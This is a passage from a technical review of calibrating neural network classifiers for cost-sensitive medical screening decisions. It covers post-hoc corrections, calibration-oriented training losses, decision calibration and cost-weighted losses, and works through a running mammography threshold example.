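Results on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images. On four biomedical datasets of X-rays, ultrasound images, skin photographs and retinal scans, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Overconfidence has not disappeared. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 13.2% for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy. A developer therefore cannot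 predict the size or even the direction of the calibration error from a network's age or accuracy, and has to measure it on data from the intended use.

### Correcting a trained network

Post-hoc calibration leaves the network as it is and fits a function to its outputs, using labelled cases that played no part in training. The simplest such function is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

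p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all classes j.

The developer chooses the value of T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which is the correction an overconfident network needs, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The table shows the effect on one scan.

| | Normal tissue | Benign lump | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
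| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The most probable label is the same at both temperatures, so accuracy cannot change, but temperature can still change the decision. If the cost is 50 for a missed cancer and 1 for flagging anyone without cancer, the rule clears this woman at T = 1 and flags her at T = 2.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and fitting took a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, but they found that post-hoc corrections can do harm when the images encountered in use differ greatly from the held-out ones.

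With two classes, temperature scaling leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it is unsuitable for a network that consistently overstates one class. Platt scaling adds a second parameter, b. It multiplies the logit for cancer (with "no cancer" at 0) by a and adds b, then converts the result to a probability. Suppose a developer trained the network on all the cancer cases but only one in fifty of the healthy ones. Its odds of cancer are then fifty times too high, and an output of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1 in 51. Platt scaling can correct this exactly, with a = 1 and b = −ln 50, or about −3.9.

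Histogram binning and isotonic regression do not assume a formula for the correction. Histogram binning replaces every output in a bin with the share of held-out cases in that bin that had cancer. Isotonic regression also learns the bin boundaries, while ensuring that the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises. Both methods produce corrected probabilities that change in steps. If one step covers outputs from 1% to 3%, every woman in that range receives the same probability, and the rule must flag all of them or none.

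For several classes, matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones. With K classes it has K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100, and it easily overfits the held-out cases. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, it raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. Kull and colleagues proposed Dirichlet calibration in 2019. It applies a similar transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities and penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. It is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities.

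Berta and colleagues compared dozens of these methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They mainly measured each method's win rate, the share of competing methods it beats on the Brier score. On two-class problems, Platt scaling and two slight variants of it did best on average. With more classes, Dirichlet calibration hardly improved on temperature scaling, and structured matrix scaling did best. Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but adjusts its penalties to the numbers of cases and classes. Its win rate was close to 95% on image datasets with several classes. These results suggest that flexible corrections can do better than simple ones if the penalty suits the problem, whereas Guo and colleagues had concluded that simple ones work best.

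How much a correction helps depends on the uncorrected model. On tabular data and older kinds of model, such as decision-tree ensembles, Berta and colleagues found that uncorrected outputs did about as well as those given a typical correction. On two-class image problems, including breast ultrasound and pneumonia X-rays, uncorrected networks had a win rate below 20%, but that result comes from only 13 experiments on three datasets.

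All these methods treat the held-out labels as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that they assume one definite label per case, which is a problem when annotators disagree. Such disagreement is common in medical imaging, and Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that wrong labels disturb calibration more than they disturb training. The problem is worse for rare diseases. If 0.5% of a group of women have cancer and 2% of the labels are wrong at random, about 2.5% of the group will be labelled as having cancer, and a correction fitted to those labels would raise the whole group's predicted risk above the 2% threshold.

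A single correction also treats all cases with the same output alike. If the network overstates the probability of cancer in women with dense breast tissue and understates it in others, the errors can cancel in the held-out data. To address this, Lavi and colleagues group cases by features the network has learned and fit a correction for each group. They pull each group's correction towards the overall one so that small groups do not produce erratic results. On six tabular datasets, the method matched or improved on strong single corrections in cross-entropy and Brier score.

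### Losses designed for calibration

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

−(1 − p(y))^γ log p(y),

where y is the true class and γ is a number that the developer sets, often 2. For an example with a 90% probability on the true class, the factor is 0.01, so the network gains almost nothing by raising that probability further. Label smoothing changes the target instead. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, training aims for 95% on the labelled class and 5% on the other. As Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, explain, both methods amount to cross-entropy with an added reward for high entropy.

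Neither loss is proper. A network that minimised the smoothed loss perfectly would never give a probability of cancer below 5%, so a 2% threshold would flag every woman. Focal loss shifts the output further. With two classes and γ = 2, the expected loss for a woman whose true probability is 1% is lowest when the network gives about 15%. In practice, overfitting pushes the probabilities in the other direction and the two errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly at 2%. A developer who uses either loss with a fixed threshold needs to check the probabilities on held-out cases, and probably to correct them.

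Socrates Loss, the proposal of Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, adds an extra output to the network for an "unknown" class. The loss for one example is

−(1 − p(y))^γ × [t log p(y) + β(1 − t) log p(unknown)].

The first factor comes from focal loss. The target t starts at 1 and gradually moves towards the probability that the network has been giving the true class. If the network keeps getting an example wrong, t falls and the "unknown" term gains weight. The penalty β is the amount by which the probability of the most likely wrong class exceeds that of "unknown", or zero if it is no higher. Suppose the network gives 60% to the true class, 25% to a wrong one and 5% to "unknown". Then β is 0.20, and training shifts probability from the wrong class to "unknown" until "unknown" ranks above the wrong class.

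Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested the loss on four image datasets and averaged each result over five training runs. The table gives the ECE in per cent for networks trained from scratch. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | Focal loss | Brier score as loss | Socrates Loss |
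|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.09 | 4.67 | 6.27 | 7.21 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.17 | 3.03 | 7.48 | 6.47 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.17 | 2.90 | 6.49 | 4.33 | 2.86 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.28 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 3.08 | 0.81 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 4.77 | 1.32 | 2.49 |

Socrates Loss had a lower ECE than focal loss in every row, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of cross-entropy. Its advantage over ordinary training followed by temperature scaling is much less clear, since it did much better on Food-101, worse on SVHN and about the same on the rest. On CIFAR-10, vector scaling, a correction with separate parameters for each class, reduced the cross-entropy network's ECE to 2.63%, well below that of Socrates Loss.

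Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of the Socrates networks. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, it raised the ECE from 3.45% to 9.41%. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed for overconfident networks. That explanation is doubtful, since a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence and the method worked well on the underconfident ConvNeXt. The cause may instead be that the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy need not have the lowest ECE, and the extra class may also interfere with the fit.

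*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis and colleagues, October 2026) trains the network and its correction together on the same data, with smaller learning steps for the correction. In the simplest version, the network's own last layer serves as the correction, so the only change to ordinary training is that this layer learns more slowly. On CIFAR-100 with a 101-layer ResNet, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5% and the Brier score (summed over all classes) fell from 0.60 to 0.41, compared with 0.53 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the new method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training and had a slightly worse Brier score than temperature scaling.

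Part of the CIFAR-100 gain may come from fixing a poor training set-up. The ordinary network in that comparison was right only 65% of the time, while Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues reached 78% with cross-entropy and a ResNet of similar depth. The method is more appealing in practice when one network performs many tasks. On photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, it replaced 40 separate corrections and raised average accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8%.

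### Post-hoc or training-time correction

The two approaches differ in the data they need and in what they can change.

| Method | Held-out labels | Most probable label | Ranking by cancer probability (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Needed | Never changes | Never changes |
| Platt scaling (a > 0) | Needed | Can change | Never changes |
| Isotonic regression | Needed | Can change | Ties, no reversals |
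| Histogram binning | Needed | Can change | Ties, possible reversals |
| Changed training loss | For tuning only | Can change | Can change |

Temperature and Platt scaling don't change how the network ranks cases, so with two classes they affect decisions in the same way as moving the threshold. If the right temperature is 2, applying the 2% threshold to the corrected probabilities gives the same decisions as applying a 0.04% threshold to the raw ones. A cancer that the network ranks below thousands of healthy scans stays below them after the correction. Only changing the network itself can move it up, and training with a new loss function could just as easily make the ranking worse.

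With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels for each scan but can change which scans have the highest confidence. At T = 1, a scan with logits of 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 73%, and a scan with logits of 10, 8 and 8 has a confidence of 79%. At T = 2, the first scan has the higher confidence, at 62% compared with 58%. If a hospital uses confidence to select which cases to send to a radiologist, temperature scaling can therefore change the selection.

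The need for held-out labels is hardest to meet for rare diseases. At the cancer rate in Burnside's data, 5,000 held-out examinations would contain about 49 cancers, and few of those would have outputs near 2%. Such a set is much better suited to fitting the two parameters of Platt scaling than to fitting a flexible curve. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also object that a post-hoc correction is lost when another team trains the network further for a new task, because the correction is not part of the weights.

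Even so, the evidence favours training for accuracy first and correcting confidence afterwards. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) supports this order in a simplified mathematical setting, where tuning for the lowest classification error and then applying temperature scaling gave the best test error and a calibration error of around 0.1%. The correction is also easy to refit when a hospital's patients change. A training-time method makes most sense when labelled cases are too scarce to set any aside, but the hospital still needs some labelled cases of its own to check whether outcomes given a 2% probability occur about 2% of the time.

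## When calibrated confidence still gives wrong cost estimates

The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so a low value does not show where the remaining errors lie. In screening, an error of a few percentage points is harmless for most people but harmful for those near the 2% threshold, who may be too few to affect the average.

### A small error in an expensive place

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people. The network gives 200 of them a 1% probability of cancer, but 5% of them have it. All its other probabilities are correct. The gap of four percentage points affects one person in fifty, so the ECE is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08%, far below the 1.3% that Guo and colleagues reached with temperature scaling. The table gives the cost of each decision for the 200 people.

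| Decision | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear all 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Flag all 200 | 198 | 190 |

Under the minimum-expected-cost rule, the hospital clears all 200 because 1% is below the threshold. Ten of them have cancer, so the hospital's cost estimate is 400 too low, and clearing the group costs 310 more than flagging everyone in it.

A much larger calibration error can leave the decisions unchanged. If the network gives 2,000 people a 30% probability and half of them have cancer, the ECE is 4%, fifty times as high. The rule flags these people at either 30% or 50%, so the error adds no cost. But it makes the cost estimate too high, because the hospital expects 1,400 false alarms and gets 1,000.

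### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by its effect on costs. They start from a set of cost matrices that users of the network might have. The columns of a matrix can be any actions, such as treating a patient or sending her home, and each matrix has its own minimum-expected-cost rule. The network is decision-calibrated for the set if, for every matrix R and every rule δ that belongs to some matrix in the set with the same number of actions,

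E[Σ p(k) R(k, δ(p))] = E[R(y, δ(p))],

where p is the network's list of probabilities, the sum runs over all classes k, y is the true class, and E is the average over the population. A user can compute the left side from the probabilities alone. The right side is the cost that the user actually bears.

This condition gives users two guarantees. First, they can calculate the expected cost of their own rule before they know any outcomes, which helps because a hospital may never learn what happened to the people it sent home. Second, they cannot reduce their costs by switching to the rule for another cost matrix in the set, because their own rule has the lowest predicted cost by construction and the predicted cost of every rule in the set equals its actual cost. Both guarantees fail in the screening example. A hospital that considered a miss as bad as 200 false alarms would have a threshold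 of about 0.5% and would flag the 200 people. If nobody else has a probability between 0.5% and 2%, the first hospital would save 310 by using that rule.

The strength of the guarantees depends on which matrices are in the set. Suppose the network also gives 800 people a 1.5% probability of cancer, although only 0.5% of them have it. The hospital clears both groups. It expects to miss 14 cancers and does miss 14, so its cost estimate of 700 is right. If the set contains only this hospital's matrix, the network is decision-calibrated, even though flagging the 200 would still save 310. If the set contains all two-action matrices, it includes one with a threshold of 1.2%, which clears the 200 and flags the 800. The predicted and actual costs then differ, so the network is not decision-calibrated for that set.

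Zhao and colleagues prove that the older kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Top-label calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users whose mistakes all cost 1 and for whom answering "I don't know" costs a fixed amount between 0 and 1. It therefore guarantees nothing to a user for whom one kind of mistake costs fifty times as much as another. Class-wise calibration covers unequal costs for false positives and false negatives, but only for one class at a time, while full calibration covers every cost matrix.

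Calibration can serve to make cost estimates accurate or to make forecasts come true, two aims that Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) contrast in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. Their example is a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time, which officials use to sort them into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The probabilities do not match the graduation rates, but pupils in the high-risk category do graduate least often, so in that sense the category comes true. Whether officials can predict the cost of putting pupils in the wrong category depends on the costs they assign. The two aims coincide under suitable definitions when there are two outcomes, but with more outcomes a network can achieve one without the other.

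### Why full calibration is hard to test

To test full calibration, a developer has to compare each list of probabilities with the outcomes of the cases that received it. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible lists for two classes, 8,008 for seven and 92,378 for ten. At 30 cases per list, testing a ten-class network that produced every list would take about 2.8 million labelled cases. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut note in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) that the data needed grow exponentially with the number of classes, even assuming that frequencies change smoothly from one list to the next. Without such an assumption, the calibration error is impossible to estimate even for two classes, because a network that never repeats a probability supplies only one outcome for each value.

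Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of actions, K, instead of the number of classes. For a given decision rule, the cost estimates are right for every cost matrix if, among the cases that receive each action, the average probabilities match the class frequencies. Because an expected cost is a weighted sum of probabilities, two actions have equal expected cost along a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). The test therefore only has to consider divisions of the space of probability lists into K parts with straight boundaries. The number of labelled cases it needs grows polynomially with K, 1/ε and the number of classes, where ε is the tolerated error.

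The same idea leads to a method for correcting a trained network:

1. Find the division into K parts with the largest total gap between average probabilities and class frequencies.
2. Calculate the gap for each class within each part.
3. Add these gaps to the probabilities of every case in the part, adjusting the result if it is no longer a valid list of probabilities.
4. Repeat until the largest total gap is below ε.

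If the average predicted probability of cancer in one part were 1% but 5% of the people in it had cancer, step 3 would add four percentage points to each person's predicted probability. The number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², and the squared error of the predictions does not increase, apart from a small sampling error.

Step 1 is the weak point because its search may miss the worst division, in which case the correction can stop while a costly error remains. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones so that they can search by gradient descent. According to Hegazy and colleagues, an exact search takes time exponential in the number of classes, even when there are only two actions.

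### Tests on skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested decision calibration on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. Their network was about 90% accurate. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing, and applied temperature scaling before every other correction. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat lesions, with high costs for leaving malignant ones untreated. The actual cost was generally much higher than the predicted cost before decision calibration, but almost matched it afterwards.

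To test the method more broadly, the team generated 500 cost matrices with three actions, drawing every entry from a normal distribution. The gap between predicted and actual cost shrank within about five rounds, both on average and for the worst matrix, and ended up smaller than with Dirichlet calibration. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and the squared error fell by 0.010. The actual cost of the decisions fell only slightly, so the main benefit was more accurate cost predictions.

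On ImageNet, the team used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy rose by 0.30 percentage points on average and the squared error fell by 0.0017. The method still narrowed the cost gap with 1,000 classes, but it helped less, needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration performed much worse with that many classes. Both experiments provide little evidence about a cost ratio of 50 to 1, because random matrices rarely have one entry that is much larger than the rest.

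All of this assumes a fixed cost for each combination of class and action. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, harm may grow faster than the quantity itself. A common workaround describes the outcome by m features chosen so that the cost is a weighted sum of them, but m can be enormous. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if users always choose the action with the lowest expected cost, checking decision calibration takes a number of cases at least proportional to √m. The dependence on m disappears if users instead choose at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × expected cost). That would be an odd policy for a hospital, since it would flag a woman with a 1% probability of cancer 38% of the time at β = 1 and 0.7% of the time at β = 10.

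### Calibration Decision Loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much a decision-maker loses through miscalibration. For a given decision task with two possible outcomes, they replace each prediction with the observed frequency among the cases given that prediction, and calculate how much the average payoff rises. The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such rise over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

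The ECE counts every gap between prediction and frequency, but a decision-maker loses only when a gap changes the choice of action. In an example from Hu and Wu, half the predictions are 40% where the true frequency is 20%, and the other half are 60% where it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2. If false alarms and misses cost the same, the threshold for acting is 50%, and the miscalibration adds no cost because each prediction is on the same side of the threshold as its true frequency. If a false alarm costs 0.3 and a miss 0.7, the threshold is 30%. The 40% predictions then lead to action where the true frequency of 20% doesn't justify it, which adds 0.05 to the average cost per case.

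Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE,

and argue that the ECE often greatly overstates the loss. The screening example seems to show the opposite, but the difference comes from the units. The avoidable cost of 310 is 0.031 per person screened. Dividing by 50, so that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, gives 0.00062, which is slightly less than the ECE of 0.0008. In the original units the loss is almost forty times the ECE.

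The running example has a tighter limit. For a person whose true probability of cancer is q, clearing costs 50q and flagging costs 1 − q, so the wrong choice costs an extra 51 × |q − 1/51|. The rule makes the wrong choice only if q and the network's probability p are on opposite sides of 1/51, so the extra cost is at most 51 × |q − p|. Its average is at most 51 times the ECE (calculated for each distinct probability, without bins). An ECE of 1% therefore allows an extra cost of up to 0.51 per person. In Burnside's mammography data, clearing everyone would have cost 0.49 per examination, so an ECE of 1% does not prove that following the network costs less than not screening.

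### How much data a test of decision loss needs

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, in general, no finite number of labelled cases is enough to estimate the CDL. Its definition allows any correction of the probabilities, including one that changes erratically from one value to the next, and no finite sample is enough to tell whether such a correction is a real improvement or only fits noise.

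Their solution is to limit the corrections. The amount of data needed then depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of distinct probabilities that the allowed corrections can split, in every possible combination, into those above a threshold and those below. Estimating the restricted loss to within ε takes roughly d/ε² labelled cases, and any test needs at least a number proportional to √d. If a correction may never reverse the order of two probabilities, d is 1. If it may cross each threshold only a limited number of times, d is still finite. If the only requirement is that the corrected probability change no faster than the original one, d is infinite, because the correction can still cross a threshold any number of times in tiny steps.

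Even with d = 1, the general bound requires many cases when costs are very unequal. Detecting a loss of 0.00062, as in the screening example, would take on the order of 1/0.00062², or 2.6 million, cases. That figure covers the worst case over all two-outcome tasks at once. A hospital that knows its own threshold can instead check the people just below it, although this means following up people it has cleared. Among the 200, it would find ten cancers where the network predicted two. If the network's prediction were correct, ten or more would occur in fewer than one in 20,000 such samples.

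Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the standard algorithm for isotonic regression finds a single correction that does about as well as the best order-preserving correction for every two-outcome cost matrix. Two hospitals with different cost ratios can therefore use the same correction. The restriction on order still matters for the 200 people at 1% and the 800 at 1.5%. The group with the lower output has the higher cancer rate, so isotonic regression merges them and gives everyone 1.4%. The rule then clears them all, and the saving of 310 is lost.

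### Utility-aware calibration

For networks with many classes, Hegazy and colleagues test a user's cost estimate directly. They describe the user's aims by a utility between −1 and 1, which could be a cost with its sign reversed, divided by the largest possible cost. For each case, the network's probabilities give an expected utility v, and the true class later determines the actual utility u. The utility calibration error is

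max |E[(u − v) × 1(v in I)]|, over all intervals I,

where 1(v in I) equals 1 if v lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. Searching every interval removes the need to choose bins. The underestimate of 400 for the 200 people, spread over 10,000, contributes 0.04 per person in the original cost units.

If this error is small, predicted utility is close to a calibrated forecast of actual utility. For a user who acts whenever v exceeds some level, applying an order-preserving correction to v can reduce the paper's measure of decision loss by at most twice the error. For a single utility, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled cases, regardless of the number of classes. The test does not show that the user's decisions are good, because it could confirm an accurate forecast of a very high cost, though that forecast would at least warn the user.

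A developer often does not know the users' utilities in advance. Hegazy and colleagues therefore consider whole families of utilities, such as those that assign a fixed value to each outcome and those that depend on how highly the network ranked the true class. For these two families, a number of labelled cases roughly proportional to the number of classes is enough to check any utility. Finding the worst utility in a family can be computationally infeasible, so the researchers draw 1,500 utilities at random and examine how the errors vary across them.

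They compared corrections for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the largest utility calibration error within a family that they could search completely. This family covers the probability of each class and the chance that the true class is among the network's top K guesses, for every K. "Patching" is their own correction, which repeatedly finds the worst error in that family and reduces it.

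| Correction | Brier score | Top-label ECE | Largest utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 9.5% | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 2.1% | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 3.5% | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 3.2% | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 1.4% | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 1.1% | 0.022 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than vector scaling but a higher utility error, so choosing by ECE alone would have been a mistake for some users. Patching had the lowest utility error, as expected, since it targets that error, while Dirichlet calibration had the best Brier score. On the randomly drawn utilities, vector scaling was the best correction for the rank-based family and the worst for the family with fixed values, so a correction that suits one user may not suit another. None of these utilities resembles a cost matrix that weights one miss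 as heavily as fifty false alarms, so a hospital would need to repeat the test with its own costs.

### Averages, groups and individuals

All of these measures average over everyone who receives similar outputs. Gopalan and Hu warn in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) that a predictor can be calibrated for a whole population but badly wrong for patients with a particular medical history, if those patients are a small share of the data.

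The earlier model, which gives each of 10,000 women a 1% probability of cancer when 100 of them have it, has a CDL and an ECE of zero. But if 500 of the women have a family history of cancer, and 30 of the 100 cases are among them, clearing those 500 has a predicted cost of 250 and an actual cost of 1,500. Flagging them would cost 470. Correcting the model's output can't distinguish these women from the others, because all 10,000 have the same output.

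Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many groups as well as overall. Someone has to choose the groups, and small groups provide little evidence. In a group of 50 women with a true cancer rate of 1%, three or more cancers will occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. A developer who treats that result as a warning and checks 100 such groups should expect one or two false warnings. Zhao and colleagues add that extending decision calibration to groups is much harder for complex inputs such as medical images, and would require assumptions about how costs depend on the image.

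Guarantees for one person are usually impossible. A woman either has cancer or does not, so we cannot tell from her outcome whether 1% or 6% was the right probability for her. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe decision calibration as a guarantee to the hospital, which treats many patients, rather than to each patient. Two calibrated networks can even give the same woman different probabilities, such as 1% from a network that ignores family history and 6% from one that uses it. Both probabilities match the cancer rates in the groups they describe, but the rule clears her with the first network and flags her with the second.

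## Loss functions that weight errors by their cost

Including misclassification costs in the training loss might make a network better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, because training then adjusts the parameters mainly to avoid high-cost errors. A correction fitted after training cannot make this improvement. However, most of these losses are not proper, so the network's outputs are no longer estimates of probability. The losses also differ in how much of the cost matrix they can represent.

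### Class-weighted cross-entropy

The simplest cost-sensitive loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a weight for its true class:

−w(y) log p(y).

In the running example, w is 50 for women with cancer and 1 for healthy women, which has the same effect as including every cancer case fifty times in the training data. With two classes, these weights fully distinguish the two kinds of error, because each class can be mistaken for only one other. With three or more, they weight all errors on the same true class equally, so a cancer mistaken for a benign lump gets the same weight as one mistaken for normal tissue, although the second error is more harmful.

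Weighting also changes what the outputs mean. If q(k) is the true probability of class k, the expected loss is −Σ w(k) q(k) log p(k). Without the weights, this sum is lowest when p equals q. With them, w(k) q(k) takes the place of q(k), so the best output is

p(k) = w(k) q(k) / Σ w(j) q(j), summing over all classes j.

For a woman whose true probability of cancer is 10%, the best output is 5/(5 + 0.9), or about 85%.

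In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) checked this formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% had the label "pneumonia". They trained convolutional networks with pneumonia weighted 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as its absence, and averaged several networks at each setting to reduce chance variation. The networks with equal weights were calibrated, while the others overstated the probability of pneumonia by close to the amount that the formula predicts. For example, with a weight of 99, the formula gives a predicted probability of 67% when the true probability is 2%.

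Because the developer knows the weight, they can correct the distortion without held-out labels. For two classes and a relative weight w, the corrected probability is p / (p + w(1 − p)), which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln w. In Caplin and colleagues' plots, the corrected outputs are close to the observed pneumonia rates. The formula removes only the effect of the weights, so a network that would have been overconfident without them is still overconfident after the correction.

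The output of a weighted network already reflects the costs, so the right threshold for it is 50%. A woman whose true probability of cancer is 1/51 gets an output of 50%. If the hospital applies the 1/51 threshold to these outputs, it counts the costs twice. An output of 1/51 corresponds to odds of 1 to 50, which the weighting has multiplied by 50, so the true odds are 1 to 2,500 and the effective threshold is a true probability of 1/2501, or 0.04%. A woman with a true probability of 0.2% gets an output of 9%, and the hospital flags her at an expected cost of 0.998, compared with 0.1 for clearing her. About 1% of the examinations in Burnside's data found cancer, so the hospital would flag every woman except those with less than about a twenty-fifth of the average risk.

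### Losses that include the whole cost matrix

To distinguish between wrong classes, a loss has to depend on the probability that the network gives to each of them. The most direct way is to train on the expected cost itself:

Σ R(y,i) p(i), summing over all predicted classes i.

This loss depends on the direction of an error whenever the cost matrix does. If p is the network's output for cancer, the loss is 50(1 − p) for a woman with cancer and p for a healthy woman. Averaged over women whose true probability of cancer is q, it equals 50q + p(1 − 51q). This is linear in p, so the best output is 100% if q is above 1/51 and 0% if it is below. A network that minimised this loss would give the right decision for every woman, but its output would not show how close the decision was.

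Galdran, Dolz and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images*, used this loss to train networks to grade eye damage caused by diabetes on a scale from 0 (none) to 4. The networks got stuck assigning every image to grade 0 or grade 2, the two most common grades. One likely cause is that the slope of the expected cost nearly disappears once a network puts almost all the probability on one class, even a wrong one, so training barely corrects the error. Cross-entropy does not have this problem because it keeps rising as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

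The researchers therefore kept an ordinary loss and added the expected cost as a second term, which they call cost-sensitive regularisation:

L(y,p) + λ Σ M(y,i) p(i), with M(k,i) = (k − i)²,

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. Mistaking grade 4 for grade 3 costs 1, and mistaking it for grade 0 costs 16. But mistaking grade 0 for grade 4 also costs 16, so this matrix accounts for the distance between grades and not for the direction of the error. The method itself accepts any matrix, including an asymmetric one.

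Galdran and colleagues tried an asymmetric matrix, but they based the asymmetry on how often specialists disagree, not on harm. In their reference data, individual specialists gave grade 0 (healthy) to 46% of the images that a panel had placed in grade 1. The team reduced the penalty for such common confusions because they considered the labels unreliable there. As a result, the penalty for calling a grade-1 eye healthy is only 0.016 higher than for grading it correctly, while the penalty for calling a healthy eye grade 1 is 0.496 higher. A screening programme needs the larger penalty on missed disease.

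The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa on the Eyepacs collection of retinal photographs. This measures agreement between predicted and labelled grades, penalising each disagreement by the squared distance between the two grades; 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The third loss is a form of label smoothing that gives more probability to neighbouring grades than to distant ones.

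| Ordinary loss | Alone | With squared-distance term | With disagreement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Focal loss | 74.7 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| Neighbour smoothing | 77.1 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Adding the extra term improved results with every ordinary loss. Some gain was to be expected, because the term penalises the same squared distances as the kappa score. The gain did not make the network safer in every respect. The best version scored 78.7, against 74.0 for an earlier grading network called DR|graduate, but it graded 26% of grade-2 eyes and 7% of grade-4 eyes as 0, compared with 11% and 2% for DR|graduate.

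With the matrix of the running example, the regularised loss also distorts probabilities, but in a more convenient way than class weights do. If c(i) is the expected cost of label i under the true probabilities, the best output is

p(i) = q(i) / (μ + λ c(i)),

where μ is the number that makes the outputs add up to one. At λ = 1, a true 10% becomes about 79%. At a true probability of 1/51, however, the two labels have the same expected cost, and the best output is 1/51 as well. Higher probabilities move up and lower ones move down, so none crosses the threshold. A hospital should therefore go on using 1/51 with a two-class network trained in this way, whereas it should use 50% with a class-weighted one.

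Caplin and colleagues describe another loss with a full matrix of weights. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and weights each answer by the pair of classes involved. The best output for class i is

q(i) β(i,i) / Σ q(k) β(k,i), summing over all true classes k,

where β(k,i) is the weight on the answer for class i when the true class is k. Suppose a scan has true probabilities of 70% for normal tissue, 20% for a benign lump and 10% for cancer, and the developer sets a weight of 50 on "normal tissue" when the truth is cancer and 1 everywhere else. The output for normal tissue falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 + 5), or 12%, while the other two stay at 20% and 10%. The outputs no longer add up to one, but the distortion follows a known formula. The chest X-ray experiment tested only the two-class case.

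### Risk-Calibrated Loss

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, use a matrix that depends on the label the network currently ranks highest. They sort the classes of a medical dataset into a benign group and a malignant group and multiply the cross-entropy of each example by an entry M(y,ŷ) of what they call a severity matrix, where ŷ is the top-ranked label:

M(y,ŷ) × (−log p(y)).

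| True class | Top label benign | Top label malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 | α = 5 |
| Malignant | β = 20 | 1 |

The loss multiplier is 1 for a correct label or a confusion within the same group, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed malignancy, so it depends on the direction of the error. For a new dataset, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend setting β by the severity of the disease, then adjusting α until the false alarm rate on held-out cases is tolerable.

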